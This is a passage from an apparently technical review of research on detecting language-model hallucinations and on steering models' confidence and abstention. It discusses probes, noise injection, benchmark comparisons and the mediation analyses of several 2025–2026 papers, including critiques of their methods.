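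They then used the labels to find, for each prompt, the direction that best separates right from wrong answers. The formula is nearly the same as for the best linear probe. The ratio rose to 7.26 along this direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 150 points in 384 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups. The 87.2% accuracy on answers left out of the fitting is more informative. Each direction was fitted to a single prompt, and Ricco and colleagues did not test whether it transfers to others. Someone who has labelled 30 to 50 answers to a question can use this method to sort the remaining hundred, but they probably already know the correct answer.

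### The path through the layers

A third idea is to follow the activation as it changes from layer to layer. Mir (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Truth*, which shares only its main title with Marks and Tegmark's paper. The method, Layer-wise Semantic Dynamics, averages the activations of a statement's tokens at each layer of GPT-2, a very small model (117 million parameters). A sentence encoder produces a second vector from the same statement, and two small networks map both vectors into a shared space. Training pushes the cosine between them towards 1 for true statements and below zero for false ones.

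Mir then computes three quantities from the mapped activations h₁, h₂, … and the mapped encoder vector e:

alignment = cos(h_l, e)

speed = |h_(l+1) − h_l|

turning = the cosine between one step, h_(l+1) − h_l, and the next

A classifier using these features reached an AUROC of 0.959 on a mixture of TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and artificial pairs such as "The French Revolution began in 1789" and "… in 1812".

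The path's average speed was 0.263 and its average turning was 0.342 for both true and false statements, so neither helped tell them apart. Only alignment, which the training had optimised, and quantities derived from it differed. Final alignment was 0.855 for true statements and −0.285 for false ones. The paper calls the encoder's vector the ground truth, but the encoder receives only the statement, not a correct answer to compare it with. The information about what is true comes from the training labels, so the method is closer to a trained probe than to a geometric law about hallucination. The paper also gives a balanced accuracy of only about 0.73 at the end of training, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.959.

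Layer-path scores that need no labels have had mixed results. In the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, two versions of one such score, Chain-of-Embeddings, had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.63 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.63 to 0.76 on Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Factual errors that angles cannot separate

Sentence encoders have a more basic limitation because their training places texts with similar topics and wording close together, whether or not the texts are true. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses this to predict which errors an encoder can help detect. Answers that ignore a supplied document and stay close to the question have a recognisable angle, as do answers that invent a mechanism from another field. But if someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Sydney" and "Canberra" lie in almost the same direction from the question, so the angle does little to distinguish the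 wrong answer from the right one.

Marín tested this on 817 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. Ranking answers by their cosine with the question gave an AUROC of 0.365, so the false answers were usually closer to the question. A second score, the angle between the step from question to answer and the average step for correct answers, reached 0.535, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The same score reached about 0.70 on claims that experts had marked as inaccurate.

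A logistic regression trained on the encoder's vectors did reach 0.731 on TruthfulQA. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in that dataset are longer and more hedged. That is plausible, and style may also have helped Mir's classifier, but some of the 0.731 could still reflect real information about truth. Marín calls the claim that angles cannot separate such errors a working hypothesis without a formal proof. The claim also concerns encoders, not the activations of the model that answers. On Llama-3.2-3B's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, fDBD and NCI both had an AUROC of about 0.68.

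Marín also warns about benchmarks in which a language model was prompted to write the false answers. On one of these, HaluEval, the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the encoder. Marín then built a set of 212 pairs in which a non-expert answered from memory. On this set, the rate fell to between 69% and 78%, where guessing would give 50%.

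Marín attributes the gap to traces that the instruction to write something false leaves in the text, which a detector picks up instead of the error. One of the paper's controls counts against this. When Marín prompted a language model to write plausible false answers to the same 212 questions, the rate was 73% to 76%, about the same as for the human answers. Something else about HaluEval, such as its questions or how far its false answers stray from the correct ones, probably explains much of the gap. Either way, a detector's score on HaluEval is a poor guide to how well it will detect more plausible errors.

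### Noise as a measuring instrument

Boundary distance measures how far the activations would have to move to change the model's answer, without actually moving them. A researcher can also add random noise to the activations and count how often the answer changes. In the two-token example, adding random noise between −1 and 1 to each entry makes the model switch to B in a quarter of runs for the activation (1, 1), and never for (3, 1).

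Largely the same team that adapted fDBD had tried this earlier, in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025). They generated ten answers per question with Llama-2-7B. For each answer, they drew a new random vector with entries between 0 and 0.07 and added it to the feed-forward activations in layers 20 to 32 at every token. They used the same vector in all these layers so that the noise would not cancel out. They then computed the entropy of the ten final answers.

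They first switched off random sampling, so that any variation came from the noise. The answers varied more on questions that the model got wrong. The entropy from noise alone and the entropy from sampling alone had a correlation of 0.58, so each contained some information the other lacked. On school mathematics problems, sampling alone gave an AUROC of 0.716, and combining the two raised it to 0.761. The accuracy of the most common answer rose only from 23.6% to 24.1%.

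Across six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, noise raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07 on mathematics and by at most 0.02 on trivia. The researchers suggest that the noise's effect builds up over the many steps of a mathematical argument. Noise helped in the lower, middle or upper layers, although the lower layers tolerated less of it.

Adding this noise is an intervention, but its purpose is to measure the model's uncertainty rather than to steer the model. The noise has no chosen direction, and it would be less useful for measurement if it made the model more or less accurate. It also reveals little about mechanism, because a changed answer shows that the original was fragile but not which feature made it so.

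The researchers interpret their method in Bayesian terms. Adding noise to the activations is roughly the same as slightly changing some of the model's parameters, so each run uses a slightly different model that the same training could have produced. Disagreement between these models would measure what the training data left undetermined. This is a reasonable motivation, but the team chose the amount of noise by how well it detected errors on validation questions. The results therefore show that the noise is useful for detecting errors, but they don't show that the altered models are realistic alternatives.

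### Uses that need no causal claim

An engineer can use any of these scores to decide which answers a person should check, or when the model should look up a document before answering. Phillips and colleagues use a related score to pick the sampled answer that is least unusual for its batch. As with the barometer, these uses don't require the distance or spread to cause the errors. Later experiments similarly use a probe's score to withhold answers.

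It would be a mistake to use boundary distance as a steering target without further evidence, because increasing the distance can make the model more confident in a wrong answer. Moving the activation in the example from (1, 1) to (3, 1) improves the score and raises the probability of token A from 73% to more than 99%, whether or not A is correct.

### New tasks and new models

These uses require the score to keep working on the questions people ask in practice. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this more broadly in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets and four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, Qwen3-14B. ICR Probe is a trained detector that follows how each layer updates the residual stream, and SAPLMA is an ordinary trained probe on activations.

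| Task | Perplexity | EigenScore | ICR Probe | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Summaries | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Science problems | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Computer code | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Use of software tools | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

EigenScore was the best of the four on mathematics but no better than guessing on summaries. Performance also varied by model. On the science problems, ICR Probe had an AUROC of 0.74 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.50 with Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues conclude that access to a model's activations can raise the best achievable score but does not guarantee a good one.

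EigenScore's results on question answering, between 0.59 and 0.64 across the four models, are far below the 0.80 that Chen and colleagues reported on two such datasets in 2024. Some of the gap is due to settings, since the benchmark used five answers instead of ten and made the sampling more random. With ten answers and the original amount of randomness, the noise-injection team measured an AUROC of 0.777 for EigenScore on trivia questions. Because EigenScore is so sensitive to its settings, it needs to be tested again for each model and task.

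*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompting a model to reason step by step makes its hallucinations harder to detect. The detectors it covers include LLM-Check, which applies EigenScore's formula to the tokens within a single answer.

SAPLMA, the ordinary probe, did best on four of the six tasks in the table. But Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test questions, so the trained detectors were tested on the same kinds of question they were trained on. Their AUROCs are likely to be lower on other kinds.

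## Confidence and the decision not to answer

A score can predict a model's errors even if the model doesn't use the information the score measures. To test whether a model uses its own uncertainty, researchers need a behaviour that should depend on it, such as declining to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence, tested whether it predicted abstention, and then intervened on confidence to see whether abstention changed.

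### Four phases

They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each: the correct answer, a similar wrong answer, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and "Golden Gate" is among the options. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model picks one of the four options and cannot abstain. The researchers compute its output confidence from the option probabilities, and separately ask it how likely its answer is to be correct.
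2. The model answers the same questions with a fifth option, which is to abstain.
3. The researchers steer the model while it responds to the phase 2 prompt.
4. The researchers tell the model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, which they vary from 0% to 100%.

Their main example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they ran phase 3 on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. They also ran the other phases on Gemma and two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

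The raw option probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the option scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy on 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o, it was 4.1. If the four scores are 8, 4, 0 and 0, dividing them by 4.1 lowers the top option's probability from 98% to 60%.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in phase 1. In phase 2, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. To see what predicted abstention, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

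P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

Confidence here is the phase 1 value, from before the model could abstain. Difficulty is the share of 20 runs with shuffled answer options in which GPT-4o got the question right.

Pseudo-R² measures the fit, with 0 for a regression that gives every question the same probability and 1 for perfect prediction. It was 0.106 for confidence alone, 0.019 for difficulty alone, 0.017 for the question's topic and wording, and 0.005 for how closely Wikipedia text matched the question. Confidence was by far the best of these predictors, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

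GPT-4o had an even chance of abstaining at a confidence of about 77%. Around that point, ten extra points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. For Gemma, the fitted values were β₀ = 2.692, β_C = −5.575 and β_D = −0.837. At the average difficulty of 0.66, Gemma had an even chance of abstaining at a confidence of (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66)/5.575, or 38%, so it tended to answer at much lower confidence than GPT-4o.

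In phase 4, a model that followed the instruction exactly would have an even chance of abstaining when the threshold equalled its confidence. GPT-4o was more cautious. When it was 80% confident, it had an even chance of abstaining at a threshold of only 46%. The figure was 54% for Gemma and 76% for DeepSeek. Gemma hardly responded to the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore shows that it can follow such a rule, but doesn't show that it usually does.

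### Steering Gemma

To build a steering vector, Kumaran and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the phase 2 prompt, just before the model gives its choice. They kept only questions that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by a margin:

m = probability of the best real option − probability of abstaining

They picked 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions from the top and bottom of this ranking, balanced so that neither group favoured one option number. The vector was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They scaled it to 3% of the typical length of the activation and multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, then added it to raise confidence or subtracted it to lower confidence. The largest change was 6% of the activation's length, far less than Ferrando and colleagues used to make Gemma 2-2B decline to answer.

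The researchers added the vector at one layer at a time and tested Gemma on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The table gives the results at the two extremes, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The last two rows are derived from the rows above them.

| | Strongest push towards low confidence | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which Gemma abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
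| Questions answered | 33.5% | 93% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 14% | 43% |

The effect was large, grew steadily with the vector's strength, and reversed when the vector was reversed. This is strong evidence that the vector controls abstention, since the pattern would be surprising if the vector merely disrupted the model.

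However, steering towards high confidence didn't make Gemma better at the questions. From the lowest to the highest steering setting, the share of questions it answered rose by about 60 percentage points, but about half of the extra answers were wrong. Accuracy on answered questions fell only slightly, while wrong answers tripled as a share of all questions. The probabilities of the real options also rose, so a measure of confidence based on them would have increased while accuracy fell slightly.

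Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, the two extremes score about the same, at 6 and 7 points per hundred questions. If a wrong answer loses three points, as it might in medicine, the cautious setting scores −21 and the confident one −79.

### The mediation analysis

Steering could have reduced abstention by raising the model's confidence, or by making it more willing to answer at the same level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came from each. They computed two quantities, called mediators, for every steered question.

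One mediator is the net confidence shift, which is the change in the probability of the best real option minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other is the shift in the decision rule. The researchers fitted two curves relating abstention to the probability of the best option, one without steering and one with it. If the best option has a probability of 40%, the shift is the gap between the curves at 40%.

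One unit of steering strength raised net confidence by 0.11, and each unit of net confidence lowered the log odds of abstaining by 5.15. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an effect of −0.55 through confidence. The total effect of steering was −0.82, so the researchers attributed 67.1% of it to confidence. The effect through the decision rule was −0.22, or 26.2% of the total.

The analysis also found a direct effect of −0.32 that went through neither mediator. The three effects add up to −1.09 instead of −0.82, because coefficients in a logistic regression change scale when predictors are added. As shares of −1.09, confidence accounts for about 50%, the decision rule for 20% and the direct path for 29%. Confidence is still the largest part, but the unexplained direct path is much larger than the roughly 7% that the published percentages leave.

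Kumaran and colleagues also list two assumptions behind the causal reading: that no unmeasured factor confounds steering and abstention, and that steering changes confidence first and abstention second. The researchers set the steering strength themselves, which rules out confounding between steering and abstention, but steering could still have changed something else that affected both confidence and abstention. They checked whether question difficulty could explain the result, and the share of the effect that went through confidence barely changed, at 71.0%.

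The assumption that the confidence shift comes before the decision to abstain is harder to defend, because the net confidence shift includes the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always chose the most probable of the five options, so it abstained exactly when abstention had the highest probability. The mediator, net confidence shift, is therefore close to being a measure of the outcome, abstention.

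For example, suppose the best real option has a probability of 0.37 and abstaining has 0.25, which were the averages without steering. Now suppose a vector only makes the model more likely to output "5", the number for abstaining, raising its probability to 0.40. The probabilities of the other options shrink in proportion, so the best one falls to 0.30. The model abstains, and the net confidence shift is (0.30 − 0.37) − (0.40 − 0.25), or −0.22. The analysis would attribute much of this to confidence, even though the model's relative confidence in the four answers hasn't changed.

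Phase 4 of the study shows that this is a realistic concern. GPT-4o's confidence in the real options, measured under the threshold instruction, had a correlation of −0.91 with abstention, and the threshold added little. The researchers concluded that these probabilities already reflected the decision to abstain, so they used phase 1 confidence as their predictor. But the mediation analysis relies on probabilities from a prompt that offered abstention.

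### Confidence or the choice itself

The steering vector has a similar problem. The researchers selected the 50 questions partly by the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The probability of the chosen answer also differed, averaging 0.64 and 0.29 respectively. The difference in mean activations between the groups could therefore include confidence in the answer, a tendency to pick "5", or both. The researchers used phase 2 activations because steering vectors tend to work best in the context they came from. That is sensible for getting a strong effect, but it doesn't isolate confidence well.

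Probes on phase 1 activations support both readings. At the same position in the prompt, with no abstention option, a linear probe explained 58% of the variance in Gemma's output confidence and 39% of the variance in its stated confidence, so the activations contain information about confidence before abstention is possible. But they also predicted which questions Gemma would later abstain on, with an AUROC of 0.77 even with both kinds of confidence controlled for. Controlling for difficulty, topic and the full set of option probabilities hardly reduced the AUROC. The researchers don't know what this extra information is. A probe for correctness added nothing to the prediction, so it isn't knowledge of whether the answer is correct. If the steering vector contains some of this information, part of its effect is unrelated to confidence by either measure.

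A companion paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution about what the vector represents. In its experiments, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. Steering at the line break immediately after the answer changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating also changed it, but in later layers. Steering at the last token before the answer, the position used in the abstention study, had no effect on the rating.

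They also replaced the activation at the line break with one from another question. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered a high rating, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the same. An activation from another high-confidence question had much less effect. This suggests that Gemma evaluates an answer just after giving it and stores the result for later use.

The two studies used different kinds of question, so the comparison isn't exact, but they suggest that steering at the token before the answer leaves stated confidence unchanged, even though a probe can partly predict stated confidence from that token. The abstention vector therefore probably changes something other than the evaluation expressed in Gemma's stated confidence.

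The abstention study shows that a small push along a direction correlated with confidence can control whether Gemma answers. Since phase 1 confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, confidence probably plays some part in the decision. The steering result alone does not show how large that part is.

### Stated confidence as commitment

Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness in the abstention study. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for output confidence. But it helped predict abstention in every model, even after the researchers controlled for output confidence.

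Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, followed this up in June. A model first answers a question and, in a separate step, rates its confidence. It then sees its answer again and decides whether to commit to it, which means showing it to a fictitious user, or to abstain. For each kind of confidence, Kumaran computed a gap:

gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness

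On the factual questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence, rated from 0 to 100, predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.84 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.60, a gap of 0.24. The gap for stated confidence averaged 0.16 across eight models and several question sets, prompts and rating formats, and it was about as large in the four models that reason at length before answering. The average gap for output confidence was indistinguishable from zero, with exceptions that included gaps of 0.14 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.10 for GPT-4o on the factual questions.

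Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it were only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 50%, stated confidence will predict abstention perfectly, even if it tracks the truth poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that output confidence could explain, treating output confidence as a proxy for the evidence behind the answer. In the four models that didn't reason first, what remained of the verbal ratings predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Kumaran took this as evidence that stated confidence contains a separate signal of readiness to commit.

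That test is less decisive than it looks, because an ordinary but noisy estimate of correctness would give the same pattern if the same errors affected both the rating and the choice. Suppose the evidence for two answers is equally good and deserves 55% confidence, but the model underrates one by 10 points and overrates the other by 10. It rates them 45% and 65%, so with a cut-off of 50% it abstains on the first and gives the second. Subtracting the 55% from each rating leaves −10 and +10, which predict the choice perfectly but carry no information about which answer is correct.

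On either interpretation, a model's report that it is 90% sure is better evidence that it will stand by its answer than that the answer is right. Developers who want to catch errors should check stated confidence against whether the answers are correct, not against the model's willingness to answer.

Activations in Gemma 4 31B also predicted the decision to abstain better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran trained a probe for each at the token immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. At the best layer, the decision probe had an AUROC of 0.94. The correctness probe had an AUROC of only about 0.66. The model's confidence ratings and output confidence together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that neither measure fully captured.

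The two probe directions had a cosine of −0.01. This is less surprising given that Gemma 4's decisions to abstain depended little on whether its answers were correct. It abstained on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones.

### Steering with each signal separately

Kumaran then built two steering vectors from activations at the token after the answer. One was the difference in mean activation between the 100 questions with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and the other was the same difference for output confidence. In layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48. To separate them, Kumaran removed from each vector its component along the other. With a cosine of 0.4, this leaves 92% of the vector's length. In Gemma 3 27B, the cosine was about 0.80 at the layer where abstention was easiest to predict, which would leave 60%.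 Kumaran judged that too little of either signal would be distinct and did not attempt the experiment there. Because of this overlap, the earlier steering of Gemma 3 could not easily have distinguished the two kinds of confidence.

Kumaran tested each remaining vector in Gemma 4 on 200 other questions, adding it at the last token of the prompt that asked the model to commit or abstain. Each added vector was 12% as long as the activation. Pushing towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, probably because Gemma 4 already abstained on only about 15% of questions. The vector specific to output confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

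The activations used to build these vectors came from prompts that didn't offer abstention, so the vectors cannot simply encode a tendency to pick that option, which was one objection to the earlier study. The stated-confidence vector may still represent readiness to commit to an answer more than belief that it is correct, because the ratings tracked correctness poorly. The output-confidence vector is closer to the evidence for the answer, and its effect is the best support in these studies for the idea that a model's confidence in an answer influences whether the model gives that answer. That support comes from one model and 200 questions. Kumaran also set the steering strength to the smallest value that reliably changed behaviour, so the experiment shows that the two signals can affect abstention, but not how much they affect it without steering.

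## Directions for uncertainty that a model can put into words

The confidence vectors in the abstention experiments came from numbers, either token probabilities or the model's ratings of its own answers. Researchers can also derive directions from language, using the words a model might choose to express doubt or how unsure its answers sound. These directions are easy to interpret, and pushing the model's activations along one should change what it writes. It is less clear that they have much to do with whether an answer is right.

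### From words to directions

*U-Space*, published in October 2026, builds its four directions from two existing word lists, without labelled answers. The lists contain 61 words for uncertainty, such as "puzzling" and "inconclusive", and 348 words for certainty, such as "doubtless". The researchers used a sentence encoder to sort both lists into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness (missing information), conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They then dropped words that a model's vocabulary splits into several tokens.

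At the last layer, every remaining word already has a direction, which is its row in the unembedding. To find the matching direction in a middle layer, the researchers used the J-lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It relies on a Jacobian, a matrix of sensitivities. The number in row i and column j is how much entry i of the final activation changes per unit of a small increase in entry j of the middle-layer activation. The Jacobian is different for every prompt, so the J-lens averages it over ordinary text, including the effects on later tokens. If J is this average and u is the word's row, rescaled to match the model's final normalisation step, the word's direction in the middle layer is

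g = Jᵀu

For example, suppose activations have two entries, J is [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]], and the row for the word "unclear" is u = (1, 2). Raising the second entry of the middle-layer activation by 1 changes the final activation by (0.5, 1), which raises the score of "unclear" by 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. Raising the first entry by 1 raises the score by 1. The word's direction is therefore g = (1, 2.5).

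The direction g works for both measuring and intervening, to the extent that the average Jacobian fits the prompt. The dot product h·g estimates how strongly an activation h promotes the word, and a small push along g raises the word's score more than a push of the same size in any other direction. A trained probe lacks this property. But the property concerns word scores and does not make g a good predictor of errors.

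For each category, the researchers averaged the directions of the uncertain words and subtracted the average for the certain words. They then turned the four resulting directions just far enough to make them perpendicular to one another. For example, two directions that start 53 degrees apart each turn by about 18 degrees.

Word lists could impose categories that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also started from the model's activations and looked for matching words. For each category, they wrote 12 pairs of prompts without words that express doubt. In one pair, a question about two delivery vans either makes clear which van was partly loaded or leaves it unclear. They averaged the difference in Qwen3.5's activations between the two versions across each category's pairs, then looked for the words whose directions were closest to that average. For ambiguity, "ambiguous" ranked second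 out of 248,320 vocabulary items. The best matches for the four categories had cosines of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with about 0.06 for random directions, so the link is real but weak. The average differences for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another, which suggests that these kinds of uncertainty overlap substantially in the model.

### From four directions to one score

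To measure uncertainty, the researchers scale an activation to length 1 and take its dot product with each of the four directions, which gives four numbers, α. They can do this at every token of a model's written reasoning to show where each category is strongest. For example, when Qwen3.5 answered a question about Hamlet, the tokens where it wrote that Shakespeare never specifies which hand Hamlet used scored highest on incompleteness. The paper shows example maps for single answers but doesn't report how often the category is right.

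The score for a whole answer uses one activation, at the marker that ends the reasoning:

s = softplus(2α / |α|)

alignment = |s|

uncertainty = alignment × mean token entropy over the reasoning

Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), smoothly replaces negative numbers with values near zero, so a negative value for one category can't cancel a positive value for another. The researchers multiply by entropy because they expect the two quantities to be complementary. They cite the finding from the abstention experiments that stated confidence and output confidence each help to predict abstention.

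Dividing by |α| means that alignment depends on the relative sizes and signs of the four numbers, not on their overall size. Alignment is 2.63 whether all four are 0.3 or 0.003, and 0.63 if all four are equal and negative. An activation almost unrelated to the four directions can therefore get a top score.

### Answer length as a rival explanation

The researchers tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, three open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general academic subjects, graduate-level science, olympiad mathematics and trivia. The score had an average AUROC of 0.711 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.673 for mean token entropy and 0.678 for semantic entropy, which required ten extra answers per question.

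The answer's token count alone reached 0.686. Models tend to write more when a problem is difficult for them, and on the four benchmarks the median wrong answer was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one. Any score that grows with length will therefore look like a measure of uncertainty.

To control for length, the researchers sorted each model's answers on each benchmark into ten equal groups by length, computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. With this length matching, the AUROC for length itself dropped to 0.524, as it should. TokUR, which compares a model's predictions under small random changes to its weights, fell from 0.696 to about 0.60, while the *U-Space* score fell only to 0.692.

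The table gives results for each model, first without and then with length matching.

| Model | Length | Entropy | Alignment | Alignment × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.701 / 0.521 | 0.683 / 0.661 | 0.731 / 0.663 | 0.732 / 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.677 / 0.527 | 0.728 / 0.689 | 0.715 / 0.667 | 0.743 / 0.710 |
| Magistral | 0.678 / 0.523 | 0.608 / 0.626 | 0.685 / 0.676 | 0.657 / 0.683 |

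With length matching, the combined score beat every other method on all three models. Without length matching, it did worse than length alone on Magistral and worse than TokUR on Gemma 4, where TokUR scored 0.751.

The relevant figure depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to catch errors can easily count tokens, so the practical gain is from 0.686 to 0.711 on average. Length matching shows whether a score contains information beyond length. That information would become important if length stopped tracking errors, for example because a developer had trained the model to keep its reasoning short.

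The researchers also changed the length directly. They asked Gemma 4 the answers to 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, and forced it to count upwards for as many as 20,000 tokens before giving the same answer. Scores summed over tokens kept rising, while scores averaged over tokens, including entropy, fell towards the value for counting. Alignment changed modestly and then levelled off, because it uses only one position. This kind of padding should still lower the combined score, which includes mean entropy.

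Two further checks suggest that alignment with these directions, which come from words for doubt, measures more than the model's use of those words. Counting the uncertainty words in the reasoning predicted errors with a length-matched AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59. The combined score predicted errors equally well on the full set (0.684) and on the 77% of Gemma 4's answers whose reasoning contained none of these words (0.686).

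The same experiments provide evidence on why a probe and a difference in means point in different directions. The researchers trained both to predict errors on one benchmark and tested them on the other three. Linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 on the benchmark they were trained on, depending on the model, and 0.62 to 0.66 on the others. For difference in means, the ranges were 0.70 to 0.77 and 0.69 to 0.73. The probe did better on the training benchmark but worse on the others, as one would expect if it exploits correlations that hold in only one dataset. The *U-Space* score uses no labels, so it isn't fitted to the errors on any benchmark. With length matching, it beat the transferred difference in means on all three models, by 0.01 to 0.08.

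### Steering with the four directions

For steering, *U-Space* adds one direction u at a time:

h' = h + λ|h|u

so λ is the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. The researchers did this only in Qwen3.5, at layers 32 to 54 of 64. In one set of examples, they added the direction while the model read the question, and the answer became hesitant even though the question was simple. In another, they added the ambiguity direction during 50 tokens of the reasoning, and the model lost confidence in that passage.

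The main text presents these results as examples. The appendix adds one prompt per category at three strengths each, all with the same random seed, but gives no counts or success rates. The strengths differ between categories, from 0.03 to 0.17. Even small strengths can add up, because the researchers applied the push at 23 consecutive layers. If the direction were the same at every layer and later layers didn't alter the push, 23 pushes of 4% would total 92% of the activation's length.

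The researchers describe these results as causal evidence that the directions capture representations that shape behaviour. The examples show that the directions can change what the model writes, but the J-lens picks each word's direction because adding it raises that word's score. Adding a direction built from "unclear" and "ambiguous" should therefore produce hedging whether or not the model uses that direction when it is actually uncertain. Erasing the four directions would be a more informative test. If the model then expressed equal confidence in its right and wrong answers, that would be evidence that its uncertainty affects its wording through these directions.

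### How unsure a model sounds

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) begins with whole answers instead of single words and compares two quantities for each question. The first, verbal uncertainty, is how unsure an answer sounds. The paper defines it as 1 minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher value than "Bournemouth". In practice, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 1. The second, semantic entropy, measures how much ten sampled answers disagree.

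If a model's wording reflected its uncertainty, it would hedge more when its answers disagreed more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between hedging and disagreement was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine, and 0.05 on PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works. Many wrong answers were worded confidently despite high disagreement.

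To find a direction for verbal uncertainty, researchers asked models to hedge whenever they were unsure. They averaged the activations at the last token of each question, separately for questions that got very hesitant answers and those that got very confident ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Directions computed this way from three datasets had high cosine similarity with one another from the middle layers on. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding the direction made answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound more sure. A direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

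The same kind of rating both selects the examples and measures the result, so the direction might have captured some other property that affects the judge's ratings. Ji and colleagues therefore built a second version of the direction, selecting answers by their similarity to a list of hedging phrases. Steering with it had the same effect on the ratings.

They then used a logistic regression on verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy to detect hallucinations. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding verbal uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.797 on TriviaQA, from 0.653 to 0.660 on NQ-Open and from 0.712 to 0.757 on PopQA. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, from 0.534 to 0.754, but verbal uncertainty alone reached 0.757 there.

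Part of this gain probably comes from how the researchers defined a hallucination. They counted a refusal as not hallucinating, and refusals have high verbal uncertainty. Semantic entropy handles refusals badly because ten refusals mean the same thing, so they look like ten confident answers. Qwen2.5 declined 37% of the PopQA questions, so a score that only recognised refusals would do well there without indicating which of the remaining answers were wrong.

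### Letting the measured gap set the push

Ji and colleagues also used the two measurements to decide how strongly to steer each question:

strength = semantic entropy (scaled to 0–1) − verbal uncertainty

The researchers capped large strengths and set negative ones to zero, so the method can only add doubt. Suppose ten sampled answers split evenly into five meanings. The entropy is 2.32 bits out of a possible 3.32, or 0.70 after scaling. If the answers sound quite sure, with a verbal uncertainty of 0.1, the strength is 0.70 − 0.1 = 0.6. If they already sound very unsure, at 0.8, the difference is −0.1, so the strength is set to zero and the model is unchanged.

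The table gives averages over the three datasets, as percentages of all questions. Before steering, almost every wrong answer sounded confident, so one column covers both wrong answers and confident wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong, before | Wrong and confident, after | All wrong, after | Correct, before and after | Declined, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 48.5, 46.4 | 19.1, 27.9 |
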